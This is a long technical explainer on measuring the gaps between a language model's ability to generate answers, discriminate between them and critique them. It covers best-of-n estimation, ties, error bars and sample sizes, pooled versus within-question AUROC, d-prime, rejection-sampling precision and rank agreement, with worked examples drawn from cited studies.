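C can also score too low in this situation. If a critique points out the wrong date, a labeler can look it up, and the procedure will rightly avoid that summary. But avoiding it doesn't improve the final rating, because the rater doesn't notice dates. The labels alone then produce a positive CD gap.

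Giving the final raters the model's critiques would fix some of this, but it would bias the ratings towards whatever the critic tends to find. OpenAI's paper on code review, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), warns that critics can remove some human biases while introducing new, consistent ones. Giving raters more time or using more expert raters would be safer. The problem is also a good reason to include tasks with a programmed answer key.

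### Temperature and the number of answers

Saunders and colleagues used *n* = 2 for their main results. They sampled summaries at a random temperature above 0 and up to 1, and used the same temperature for the critiques. On the artificial tasks, they sampled answers at temperature 1 and critiques at temperature 0. Other settings they tried gave similar overall results, but with win rates closer to 50% and larger error bars.

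Low temperatures can have this effect because they make the answers more alike. Suppose a question's right answer has a probability of 70% at temperature 1 and 95% at a lower temperature. G rises by 25 points, but the most a perfect judge can add at *n* = 2 falls from 21 points to under 5. Anyone replicating the experiment should therefore fix the temperature before looking at the gaps, and report how many pairs contained one right and one wrong answer.

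### What the experiment found

The GD and GC gaps were consistently positive, except where a model couldn't do the task at all. The CD gap depended on the task:

| Task | CD gap | Which was ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Topic-based summarization | Positive | Discrimination |
| 3-SAT | Positive | Discrimination |
| Addition | Negative | Critique |
| RACE | Negative | Critique |
| Alphabetize | Negative (listed only in the appendix) | Critique |

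On summarization, the GD and GC gaps may have grown slightly with model scale, while the CD gap stayed about the same. The CD gap may have fallen with scale on most of the artificial tasks but risen on RACE. Saunders and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent trend. They plot the gaps without tabulating them, so a replication's results are easier to compare with theirs by sign than by size.

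The positive GC gaps on the artificial tasks are less impressive than they look. There, the program only marks a critique as valid or invalid, and no critique of a right answer can be valid. Let *h* be the probability that the model's critique of a wrong answer is valid. When one answer is right and the other wrong, a valid critique identifies the wrong one. Otherwise the two answers tie, and the procedure picks between them at random. Its pairwise accuracy is therefore (1 + *h*)/2, which gives

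GC gap = *p*(1 − *p*)*h*

This gap can't be negative. It is positive whenever the generator is sometimes right and sometimes wrong and the model writes at least one valid critique, so we learn very little from its sign.

The CD gap is more informative. It equals *p*(1 − *p*)(2*a* − 1 − *h*), where *a* is the discriminator's pairwise accuracy. If the model's critiques are valid for 60% of wrong answers (*h* = 0.6), the discriminator must get 80% of mixed pairs right for the gap to reach zero. On RACE, critiques were close to oracle performance, so the discriminator could barely have outperformed them.

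Critique has this advantage because the oracle checks it, so the model can guess at a flaw it isn't sure about without being penalized if it's wrong. Suppose an answer to two four-option RACE questions gets exactly one question wrong. A critic that hasn't read the passage, and picks a question and a replacement option at random, will be right one time in six. That would match a discriminator with 58% pairwise accuracy.

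Blind guessing can't explain the result on Addition, though. If one digit of a seven-digit sum is wrong, a random critique finds and corrects it only one time in 63, so the model must usually have had some idea of where the error was. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the negative gaps would disappear if a model had to judge its own critiques without the oracle, but they didn't test this on the artificial tasks.

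The positive gap on summaries is therefore more striking, because critique did worse than discrimination even though a human checked the critiques. OpenAI described it at the time as evidence that the models know about some problems that they can't or don't articulate. Saunders and colleagues also mention a more mundane possible explanation. A discriminator might recognise a particular labeler's writing style and guess that this person's summaries tend to have more flaws, which would help it predict the label without detecting any flaw that the model could have described. Labels that consistently miss certain errors, like the wrong dates above, would also produce a positive gap.

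### From two answers to eight

The paper repeats the summarization measurement with larger *n*, using human rankings as the ground truth. The discriminator's gains from best-of-*n* seemed to grow slightly with model scale. For critiques, best-of-4 was consistently better than best-of-2, but best-of-8 was possibly worse than best-of-4, and larger models didn't gain more. Saunders and colleagues take this as a sign that their critique models don't make robust discriminators, though they warn that the results are noisy.

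If the fall is real, missed flaws alone wouldn't explain it, because results level off as *n* grows when a judge is merely too lenient. For results to fall, the answers that escape criticism would also have to be worse than the ones the procedure would otherwise choose.

This is plausible for summaries because almost every decent one leaves something out, so the model can often find a minor but valid complaint. If one summary in ten has a serious error that the model never notices, and its critiques of those summaries are invalid, those summaries would rank above a decent one with a minor flaw. Two samples would include at least one of these bad summaries 19% of the time, four samples 34% and eight samples 57%. Someone replicating the experiment could check for this by reading the summaries chosen at *n* = 8 that lose to the *n* = 4 choice.

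### The limitations the authors give

Saunders and colleagues treat the lack of ground truth for summaries as a central problem. They add that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

The task was also too easy for people. A labeler needs at most about ten minutes for a summary, so assistance had little room to help, and the findings may not carry over to work that people struggle to check. For some questions, checking the critique is no easier than checking the answer. For example, a critique of a plan for climate change might raise an economic question as hard as the original one.

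Two other limitations directly affect the CD gap. First, the models learned only by imitating human examples, so they were unlikely to write a critique that no labeler would have written. Reinforcement learning might change critique ability much more than discrimination ability. Second, some flaws may be impossible to put into words, so the gap could stay large no matter how good the training is.

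The method also assumes that labelers want roughly the same thing. If one prefers short summaries and another prefers complete ones, every summary has a valid critique from somebody, and the share of flawless answers means very little. The authors admit that their setup is hard to replicate because it needs large models, a lot of human data and several rounds of training.

### Getting more out of each question

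The simplest way to measure D is to draw *n* answers, keep one and rate it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that this is wasteful for more than one value of *n*, because each value needs fresh answers. It's better to draw a larger pool of *N* answers once and average the result over every possible group of *n*.

This doesn't require going through the groups one by one. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) gives a formula for right-or-wrong answers, and *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's paper on a question-answering model that browses the web, uses the same idea for scores. Rank the pool from the judge's favorite to its least favorite, and let *q*ᵢ be the true quality of the answer in position *i*. Then

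D = Σ *q*ᵢ × C(*N* − *i*, *n* − 1) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*x*, *y*) is the number of ways to choose *y* items from *x*. The fraction is the share of groups in which answer *i* is the judge's favorite. With a pool of four and *n* = 2, there are six pairs. The top answer wins three of them, the second wins two, the third wins one and the last wins none. If the answers in order are right, wrong, right and wrong, D is (3 + 1)/6, or 67%. G is the plain average of the pool, 50%, so the estimated gap on this question is 17 points.

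The same pool gives the results for *n* = 3 and *n* = 4. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025), which evaluates reward models for images and text, draws 64 responses per question for this purpose. Measuring C this way takes more work, because every answer in the pool needs its own critique, which someone has to grade.

Tied scores need some care. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) found that rounding in the stored reward scores left only 6–40% of the values in a question's pool distinct, on average. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four answers of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives them all the same score, the quality of its selection averages about 0.74, but code that takes the first tied answer might report 0.90 if the file lists the best one first. Averaging the quality of the tied answers avoids both this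 error and the noise of choosing at random.

The scores used to choose an answer shouldn't also be used to evaluate it. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) studies this problem for noisy judges. Suppose two answers are equally good and a rater's noise has a standard deviation of one point. The higher of the two ratings will be 0.56 points too high on average, so using it would create a gap where none exists. The same can happen with C if one person both grades the critiques and rates the chosen answer, so different people should do these two jobs. *WebGPT* used a second reward model trained on separate data to address the problem, but still expected overestimates at large *n*.

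### Error bars and sample size

The error bars in the 2022 paper show one standard error, so a 95% interval is about twice as wide. Assisted labelers found 45 ± 5% of the deliberate flaws, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 55%. Saunders and colleagues calculated some of their error bars by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new test set at random from the old one, with replacement, and recalculating the result each time. They drew whole passages because questions about the same passage tend to be similarly difficult.

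The same reasoning applies to several answers to one question. A pool of eight answers contains 28 pairs, but these amount to far fewer than 28 independent observations. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, makes the general point that treating repeated samples as independent understates the standard error. This seems to be a common mistake. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is 50% too small, the real margin of error is double the reported one.

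A replicator should draw questions with replacement, or passages if several questions share one, and keep all the answers, scores and critiques that belong to each. They should then recalculate G, D and C on that draw and subtract. All three are higher on easy questions, and subtracting within each draw cancels out this shared variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for paired and clustered data that serve the same purpose without resampling.

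How many questions are enough? Take a generator with *p* = 0.7 on every question and a judge with *a* = 0.65. The GD gap is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.063. Draw two answers per question and compare the correctness of the kept answer with the average correctness of the same two. The difference is zero when both are right or both are wrong. In the other 42% of cases it is +0.5 if the judge chooses well and −0.5 if it doesn't. This gives a standard deviation of 0.318 per question, so with *Q* questions the 95% margin is

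1.96 × 0.318 / √*Q*

A margin of ±0.02 needs about 970 questions.

The number of questions required depends heavily on the design. Estimating G from a separate sample on different questions would require about 3,750 questions for each of the two estimates, because the noise would no longer cancel. If the judge instead reaches the same 65% by flagging 30% of the wrong answers and tying on everything else, as critiques do on the artificial tasks, averaging over the ties rather than breaking them at random cuts the requirement from 970 questions to about 265.

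Larger pools reduce the noise within each question but not the differences between questions. Suppose the true gap is 0.2 on half of the questions and −0.074 on the other half, which also averages 0.063. Even with unlimited answers per question, a margin of ±0.02 would require about 180 questions. Shared passages increase the number of questions needed. With three questions per passage and a correlation of 0.2 between their results, a requirement of 970 questions rises to about 1,360.

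The CD gap is harder to measure because it is usually a small difference between two judges that are both better than chance. If the critique procedure has a pairwise accuracy of 0.60 and the discriminator has 0.65, the CD gap at *p* = 0.7 is 0.021. If their errors are independent, detecting a gap of that size in 80% of attempts at the 5% significance level takes about 3,500 questions with two answers each.

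The 2022 summarization test set had 770 questions. With one pair of right-or-wrong answers per question, the margin of error would be about ±0.03 for this CD gap and about ±0.04 for the difference between two models' CD gaps. The experiment also used ratings and comparisons, so these numbers are only a guide. Still, a flat line across five models is weak evidence that the gap stays constant, because a slow improvement in critique could easily have gone unnoticed.

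### What has been measured since

Non-exhaustive searches found no 2025 or 2026 study that measures all three skills on one scale with current models. The nearest later comparison found was *CriticBench* (2024), which covers generation, critique and correction in five domains and reports a linear relationship between the three. It has no CD gap because it measures correction instead of discrimination. It also found that weaker models could sometimes evaluate a stronger model's answers better than the stronger model itself could, which is a good reason to include other models as judges in a replication.

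Recent work covers parts of the comparison. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) trains a model to score attempts at a task by an AI agent. Its "critic" outputs a number, so it is a discriminator in the terms used here. Using it to choose among eight attempts gave a success rate of 73.8%, compared with 57.9% for a random choice, so the GD gap at *n* = 8 is 15.9 points. A version with a different training objective reached only 45.6%, a negative gap of about 12 points, which shows that a discriminator can do worse than chance in practice.

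Results for critique are weaker. *Critique-Coder* (2025) had a small coding model write ten solutions to each problem and 64 critiques of each solution, but using the critiques to choose a solution did not improve results. No human or oracle checked the critiques, so this is a harder test than the 2022 version of C. *OpenCodeReasoning-II* (2025) had more success with a similar approach. Among the solutions that the model's own critiques accepted, it kept the one with the shortest critique reasoning, which worked considerably better than picking one of them at random. But the length of the reasoning isn't part of the critique's content, so the gain from using it is closer to discrimination.

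*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) likewise found that critiques, and critiques of critiques, were mostly no more accurate than the first response. In *RealCritic* (2025), which scores a critique by whether it leads to a better solution, o1-mini was the only model that improved its own work. It was the reasoning model in the comparison, so these results may be weak evidence about later reasoning models.

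*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) is a newer comparison of eight models that used GPT-5.4 as the source of correct judgements. Depending on the model, 16% to 99% of answers were right, while GPT-5.4 agreed with 88% to 96% of critiques. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly but scored 95.3% on critiques. The paper presents this as support for the claim that critiquing is easier than answering. That may well be true, but the two percentages have different baselines. If most of the answers under review were wrong, a critic that always objected would also score well.

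Two recent studies also found evidence of the pattern behind a positive CD gap, in which a model gives the right verdict but not the right explanation. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) found that when models judged whether code had a security vulnerability, reasoning errors were almost equally common behind correct and incorrect verdicts. In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on decisions that follow written rules, such as whether to accept a claim. On average, 40.2% of the correct decisions came with incomplete or inconsistent grounds.

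*RPCBench* (2026) tests whether models object to false premises in requests for recommendations. The 11 models detected the false premise about 52% of the time and averaged 0.44 on a combined score for the whole critique. Once a model had detected the problem, it could usually locate it and respond sensibly. Better detection would therefore probably help more than better explanations on this task, which is the opposite of what the 2022 summaries suggested.

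## Scoring discrimination: accuracy, thresholds and pairwise choice

A best-of-*n* score depends on both the judge's ability and the variety of the generator's answers, and it requires several answers to every question. Other discrimination scores need less data or depend less on the generator. They differ in how well a judge can score by guessing and in the purposes they suit.

| Score | Score from guessing | When to use it |
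|---|---|---|
| Yes/no accuracy | Share of the more common label | The verdicts themselves matter, and the mix of right and wrong answers is realistic |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | Comparing yes/no judges on data with different shares of right answers |
| Area under the ROC curve, pooled over questions | 50% | Deciding which answers in a large collection to trust |
| Pairwise accuracy, or area under the curve within each question | 50% | Choosing between answers to the same question |
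| Quality of the answer picked from a model's own samples | Generator accuracy | Finding out what selection gains |
| Precision after filtering | Generator accuracy | Someone can withhold or resample rejected answers |
| Rank agreement | 0 | Testing whether a model is consistent |

### Yes/no accuracy

The most direct test is to sample an answer from the model, ask the same model whether the answer is correct, and count how often the verdict is right. If the generator's accuracy is *p*, a judge that always outputs "correct" also scores *p*, so the gap between discrimination and generation appears to be zero. If the generator is right only 30% of the time, a judge that always outputs "incorrect" scores 70%, an apparent 40-point advantage over generation.

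Write *t* for the judge's true positive rate and *r* for its true negative rate. Its accuracy is *pt* + (1 − *p*)*r*, and subtracting the generator's accuracy gives

accuracy − *p* = (1 − *p*)*r* − *p*(1 − *t*)

When a model judges a single answer of its own, Davidson and colleagues define a version of their gap as the share of answers that are wrong and rejected, minus the share that are right and rejected. This difference is positive whenever the model rejects more wrong answers than right ones, which is easy if most answers are wrong.

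The difference measures a real improvement only on true/false questions, where rejecting one answer amounts to giving the other. If the model switches its answer whenever the judge rejects it, its new accuracy equals the judge's accuracy. This doesn't work on open questions, because rejecting a wrong answer such as "London" doesn't supply the right one.

### Correcting for guessing

Davidson and colleagues' main definition lets the tester choose the share of candidate answers that are wrong, α. The judge's score and its corrected version are

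*U* = (1 − α)*t* + α*r*

*U*′ = *U* − max(α, 1 − α)

The subtracted term is what a judge would earn by always guessing the likelier label. Take the judge from the earlier example, which accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones:

| Share of wrong candidates (α) | Raw score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.87 | −0.03 |
| 50% | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 70% | 0.69 | −0.01 |

The judge can still be useful when its corrected score is negative. When most candidates are wrong, the score is positive only if most of the answers the judge accepts are right. Out of 100 candidates at α = 70%, this judge accepts 27 right answers and 28 wrong ones, so its score is slightly negative. But 49% of the answers it accepts are right, compared with 30% of all candidates. When most candidates are right, the score is positive only if most of the *rejected* answers are wrong, which is hard for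 any judge of a strong generator to achieve.

The best setting for comparing judges is α = 50%, where the corrected score is balanced accuracy minus 50 points. Davidson and colleagues report balanced accuracy for their verification tasks.

No correction for guessing can make up for a bad choice of wrong candidates. Davidson and colleagues point out that a judge can reject "Banana" as the capital of France far more easily than "London". A tester can get almost any true negative rate by making the wrong candidates more or less plausible. A test of whether a model can catch its own mistakes should use the model's own wrong answers as the wrong candidates, in the proportions in which it produces them.

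### From yes/no verdicts to pairs

Balanced accuracy has a useful connection to pairwise accuracy. Suppose a judge gives separate yes/no verdicts on a right and a wrong answer to the same question, and a coin flip decides if the verdicts match. Count an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0. The judge's chance of picking the right answer is then ½, plus half the difference between its verdict on the right answer and its verdict on the wrong one. The average verdict on right answers is *t* and on wrong answers 1 − *r*, so

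*a* = ½ + ½(*t* − (1 − *r*)) = (*t* + *r*)/2

which is balanced accuracy. Putting this into the best-of-2 formula gives

GD gap = *p*(1 − *p*)(*t* + *r* − 1)

For the judge above and a generator with *p* = 0.3, the gap is 0.21 × 0.5, or 10.5 percentage points. A tester can therefore predict a best-of-2 result from yes/no verdicts without running the selection.

However, *t* and *r* have to describe the same question. Published rates usually pool all questions, which can overstate a judge's ability. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues found across 15 judges that the true positive rate was higher on easier problems, while the true negative rate had no systematic relation to difficulty. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers to easy questions and 65% of right answers to hard ones, and rejects 70% of wrong answers to both. The generator is right 90% of the time on the easy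 half of the test and 10% on the hard half. Nine out of ten right answers then come from easy questions, so the pooled true positive rate is 92% and the pooled balanced accuracy is 81%. Within a question, the balanced accuracy is 82.5% on easy ones and 67.5% on hard ones. Easy and hard questions count equally in best-of-2 here, so the average of those two figures, 75%, predicts the gap.

The error can be large with real judges. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* used public data on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, to predict the gain from replacing a single verdict with a majority vote of nine judge calls. With 64 answers per question, the prediction from pooled rates was 10.0 points, but the real gain was 4.8. The prediction from each question's own rates was 4.6.

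### Area under the ROC curve

For a judge that gives graded scores, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures how often a right answer outscores a wrong one. A pooled AUROC compares every right answer in the test set with every wrong one, and most of those pairs contain answers to different questions. A within-question AUROC compares only answers to the same question.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-question example of the earlier judge, which accepted every answer to an easy question and rejected every answer to a hard one. Each question has ten answers, with nine correct on the easy question and one correct on the hard question. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but the AUROC within each question is 0.5.

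Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the pooled figure into its two parts:

pooled AUROC = λ × (within-question AUROC) + (1 − λ) × (between-question AUROC)

where λ is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same question. In the example above, λ is 18%. On a normal test set it is tiny. If every question has the same number of answers, λ can't exceed one divided by the number of questions, so with 100 questions at least 99% of the pairs compare answers to different questions. A judge could go from perfect to hopeless at choosing between answers to the same question, and if the other comparisons stayed the same, its pooled AUROC would drop by no more than 0.005.

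Bulut also found that, on 192,000 answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, an estimate of each problem's difficulty had a pooled AUROC of 0.873, even though it ignored the reasoning being judged. Bulut then rebuilt a published method that predicts success from a model's internal activations after only four tokens of reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.849 when pooled but 0.496, about chance, within problems.

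That test looked at the very start of the reasoning, so judges of finished answers may not do as badly. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports a much smaller drop for a language model judging software patches, from 0.79 pooled to 0.75 within tasks. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues also studied finished answers, but scored them by token-level certainty, meaning how strongly the model favored particular next tokens as it wrote. For all five models tested, all four certainty measures were better at separating questions than at separating answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, the within-question figure was close to chance. A judge that reads the answer probably has an advantage over a statistic produced during generation.

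*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tried to control for difficulty another way, by comparing attempts only across questions that the same fraction of three other models had solved. A model's stated confidence still had an AUROC of 0.74, and an estimate based on the model's record of past attempts had 0.79, both well above the 0.5 expected by chance. But the compared attempts still come from different questions, and a question can be hard for one model and easy for the other three. The paper concludes that the model's record helps by showing how hard a question is for that model. Only a within-question comparison rules out this effect completely, because any score that depends on the question alone gets exactly 0.5.

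Pooling answers across questions is fine for some purposes, such as deciding which of 10,000 answers to send to a human reviewer, where it helps to know which questions are hard. It is the wrong measure for a GD gap, where the judge has to choose between answers to the same question. The simplest measure for that is the judge's accuracy over all right–wrong pairs that share a question. This gives each question the same weight as best-of-2 does. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues instead weight all questions equally, so a question with one right answer in ten counts as much as one with five in ten.

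A threshold-free score can also seem adequate when no useful threshold exists. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found AUROCs between 0.527 and 0.683 for models that stated maximum confidence in 87% to 97% of responses, so all of the signal came from the few remaining responses. Anyone planning to act on the scores needs to know their distribution as well as the AUROC.

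### Signal detection and d′

A model that scores 75% on a yes/no test and 86% on a pairwise test may be equally good at judging single answers and comparing them. Signal detection theory, which grew out of mid-century work on detecting signals in noise, offers a classical way to convert between the two scores. Dorner and colleagues cite a 1954 paper from that field, *The theory of signal detectability*, for the ROC curve.

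The theory assumes that each answer leaves the judge with a noisy impression of its quality. Impressions of right answers and of wrong answers both follow normal distributions with the same spread, but the average is higher for right answers. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. In a yes/no test, the judge accepts an answer if its impression is above some cut-off, which gives

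d′ = z(*t*) + z(*r*)

where z(*x*) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share *x* of the area below it. In a pairwise test, the judge picks the answer with the better impression. The difference between two impressions has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so

*a* = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ gives the area below a point, the reverse of z.

For the judge with *t* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.6, d′ is 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53, and the predicted pairwise accuracy is 86%. Its balanced accuracy is 75%. The two were equal in the earlier result because that judge only output yes or no and flipped a coin when its verdicts matched. A judge that can compare its impressions directly doesn't need the coin flip. Moving the cut-off wouldn't close the gap, because the best possible balanced accuracy at this d′ is 78%. If the same judge had to pick the one right answer from four candidates, it would succeed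 about 71% of the time, against 25% by guessing.

The conversion depends on its assumptions, which can be checked by making the judge stricter or more lenient and recalculating d′. The value should stay about the same. If it changes a lot, the impressions don't have the assumed shape, and reporting the whole ROC curve is better. A judge that accepted no wrong answers in the test has an infinite d′, which is a problem with small samples. Seeing two answers side by side may also change how a model judges them. Finally, d′ only puts different discrimination tests on one scale. Writing an open-ended answer has no d′, so comparing discrimination with generation requires a further step, such as putting the predicted *a* into the best-of-2 formula.

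### Pairwise choice and tournaments

A pairwise test should show each pair in both orders, so that a judge that always picks the first answer scores 50%. The test measures only how the judge ranks the two answers. Davidson and colleagues found that models trained on an updated fact often accepted both the old answer and the new one as correct. A pairwise test might show a firm preference for the new answer without revealing that the models also accept the old one.

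A tournament extends pairwise choice to more answers. With eight answers, a knock-out takes seven comparisons and a round robin, which compares every pair, takes 28. The result depends on how many of the answers are right. If a judge picks a right answer over a wrong one 80% of the time, independently, a single right answer among eight wins a three-round knock-out with probability 0.8³, or 51%. If seven of the eight are right, the wrong one wins less than 1% of the time. Interpreting a tournament score therefore requires knowing the generator's accuracy, as it does for best-of-*n*.

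Weighted voting measures more than discrimination, because the outcome also depends on how many answers give the same result. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues describe a question with five answers, four of which give the same wrong result. A judge that scores the right answer 2 and each wrong answer 1 has ranked them perfectly, but the wrong result still wins the vote by 4 to 2.

### Picking among one's own samples

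Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested whether models can pick the best of their own answers. They sampled several answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7, listed them all in one prompt, and asked the same model for the label of the best. The discrimination score is the quality of the chosen answer, and the generation score is the quality of one picked at random from the same list. Both scores therefore have the same minimum and maximum, and the gap between them is zero for a model that chooses by guessing.

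This is best-of-*n* with a judge that sees all the answers at once. Jiang and colleagues also tried scoring each answer separately and found little difference.

The paper tested 14 models from 2023 and 2024 on four benchmarks. The average gap between discrimination and generation was −0.76 points on GSM8K (grade-school maths), −0.99 on TriviaQA (general knowledge) and +0.06 on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). On MT-Bench, which rates responses to instructions out of 10, it was −0.06. Giving the LLaMA-2 chat models more examples or worked reasoning in the prompt barely helped. The null hypothesis was that discrimination is not better than generation, and the paper reports that 54 of 56 tests failed to reject it.

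The gaps are small, but the case for the null hypothesis is weaker than it looks from the count, because failing to reject a hypothesis isn't the same as finding support for it. MT-Bench has only 160 items, so a test on it could easily miss a modest gain.

The significance tests for TriviaQA are also inconsistent with the paper's question count. The paper lists 17,944 questions and reports a p-value of 0.07 for LLaMA-2 13B's improvement of 1.4 points. With that many questions, an improvement of this size can't give a one-sided p-value above about 0.03 under the paper's test, regardless of the results on individual questions. Either the tests used fewer questions than the paper lists or some of the p-values are wrong, so the "54 of 56" figure is unreliable.

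The negative average on TriviaQA comes from LLaMA-2 7B, whose accuracy fell from 37.1% to 20.2% when it chose among its own answers. Without that model, the average gap is +0.2 points. The gaps also depend on the rule for invalid responses, which gave a model the score of the worst answer on the list when it failed to output a valid label. Jiang and colleagues report that this often happened less than 5% of the time. At a 5% rate and a generator accuracy of 50%, the rule can lower a model's score by up to 2.5 points compared with picking at random, which is larger than most of the gaps in the paper.

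The strongest models mostly had positive gaps, though they had little room to improve. GPT-4-turbo went from 93.6% to 94.3% on GSM8K, and many of its lists probably contained only right answers or only wrong ones because the temperature was low. These models gained very little by choosing among their own answers, but they may still have been able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Later reasoning models may behave differently.

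In two follow-up experiments, Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong answers with ones that were easier to reject. For TriviaQA, they used correct answers to other questions, and for GSM8K, they multiplied or divided the wrong answers by 100. Discrimination improved relative to generation on both benchmarks, and on TriviaQA it far exceeded generation. These results show the "Banana" effect experimentally, so a GD gap measured with artificial wrong answers is weak evidence about self-correction.

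Jiang and colleagues also tested two models from the Flan family, which were trained to fill in missing text as well as, or instead of, continuing it. Flan-T5-XXL gained 5.8 points on TriviaQA and 6.0 on TruthfulQA. They suggest that training a model only to continue text may favor generation, but warn that the models' training data also differed.

### Filtering by a threshold

Instead of picking the best answer, a judge can accept everything above a cut-off. The natural score is precision, the share of accepted answers that are right:

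precision = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))

A judge that accepts at random has a precision of *p*, the generator's accuracy. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge's precision is also the accuracy of rejection sampling, where the generator keeps producing answers until the judge accepts one. This takes 1/(*pt* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)) attempts on average, where *t* is the share of correct answers the judge accepts and *r* is the share of incorrect answers it rejects.

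With *p* = 0.3 and the earlier judge (*t* = 0.9, *r* = 0.6), rejection sampling reaches a precision of 49.1% with an average of 1.8 attempts. Best-of-2 with the same judge uses slightly more answers and reaches only 40.5%. Dorner and colleagues prove that rejection sampling does at least as well as best-of-*n* for the same average number of samples if the ROC curve is concave, meaning it never gets steeper as the cut-off loosens.

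Precision is also the level that best-of-*n* approaches for a yes/no judge, as it did for the lenient judge in the earlier comparison. With the same selection rule, the judge here gets these results:

| *n* | Accuracy of the selected answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% |
| 2 | 40.5% |
| 4 | 47.4% |
| 8 | 49.0% |
| very large | 49.1% |

So balanced accuracy determines the gain at *n* = 2 and precision determines it at large *n*. The two can rank judges in opposite orders, because balanced accuracy depends on the difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, while precision depends on their ratio. A lenient judge that accepts 95% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones has a balanced accuracy of 75%, compared with 59.5% for a strict judge that accepts 20% and 1%. But at *p* = 0.3, the strict judge has a precision of 90%, compared with 47.5% for the lenient one, though it needs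 about 15 attempts per accepted answer.

The ratio also determines whether adding judges helps. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that a majority vote lowers precision on a question exactly when it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, going from one judge call to nine raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. For many wrong answers, most of the judges accepted the answer, so the majority vote did too. The practical effect was close to zero, and on GPQA voting helped.

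For judges with graded scores, the limit at large *n* depends on the very top of the scale. Dorner and colleagues give it as

*Lp* / (*Lp* + 1 − *p*)

where *L* is the slope of the ROC curve at its strict end. If right answers are nine times as likely as wrong ones to get a top score, then with *p* = 0.3 the limit is 2.7/(2.7 + 0.7), or 79%. They also give an exact formula for any *n* of at least 2. With *T*(*F*) as the share of right answers accepted when the judge accepts a share *F* of wrong ones,

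best-of-*n* accuracy = 1 − (1 − *p*) *n* ∫₀¹ [(1 − *p*)(1 − *F*) + *p*(1 − *T*(*F*))]^(*n* − 1) d*F*

To test it, Dorner and colleagues sampled and scored 1,000 answers to each of a few maths questions, estimated the ROC curves, and used them to predict the best-of-*n* results. The predictions were very close, with errors under one percentage point in one of the cases that looked harder. The judges scored answers from 0 to 10, and most of the tests used the average of five scores per answer to get finer distinctions. This was sensible because best-of-*n* results depend on the top of the scale.

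A high top score isn't always reliable. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* compared accept/reject judges with picking the answer scored highest by a system that combines many weak judges. On MATH-500, picking the highest-scored answer did much better, at 86–93% against about 81%. On GPQA, it reached about 43%, worse than a single judge call.

Precision doesn't measure how many correct answers a filter rejects. In the same paper, filtering single attempts at software tasks with a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of solved tasks from 32.5% to 25.1%, because a rejected patch counted as a failure and there was no second attempt. The filter discarded about 23% of the correct patches. Anyone reporting precision should also report how many correct answers the judge rejected, and whether a rejection leads to another attempt, human review or nothing.

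### Rank agreement

Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, use the term "generator-validator gap" for something quite different. They take a set of questions with candidate answers and compute two scores for each candidate: the log-odds that the model generates the answer, based on the answer's first token, and the log-odds that the model says "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether the answer is correct. The gap is small if the two sets of scores correlate strongly.

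In one example, Gemma-2-2B classifies poodles as mammals when asked, but is relatively unlikely to continue "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal". Conversely, "fruit" is its most likely continuation of a sentence about what olives are, yet it answers "No" when asked if olives are fruit. An earlier measure by Li and colleagues checked the validator only on the generator's top answers, so it would miss the poodle case.

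This measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues trained models so that their yes/no scores ranked answers in the same order as their generation probabilities. The results for Gemma-2-2B show how little the correlation reveals about either skill:

| Task | Correlation | Validator | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories of things | 0.76 → 0.94 | AUROC 0.970 → 0.935 | Accuracy 83.7% → 83.8% |
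| Word substitution | 0.58 → 0.77 | AUROC 0.861 → 0.870 | Accuracy 77.7% → 51.1% |
| TriviaQA (correct answers only) | 0.19 → 0.57 | Accepts 63.7% → 39.8% | Rank score 52.8 → 9.6 |

The rank score is higher when the generator places correct answers nearer the top of its list. On TriviaQA, the model became far more consistent but worse at both generating and accepting correct answers.

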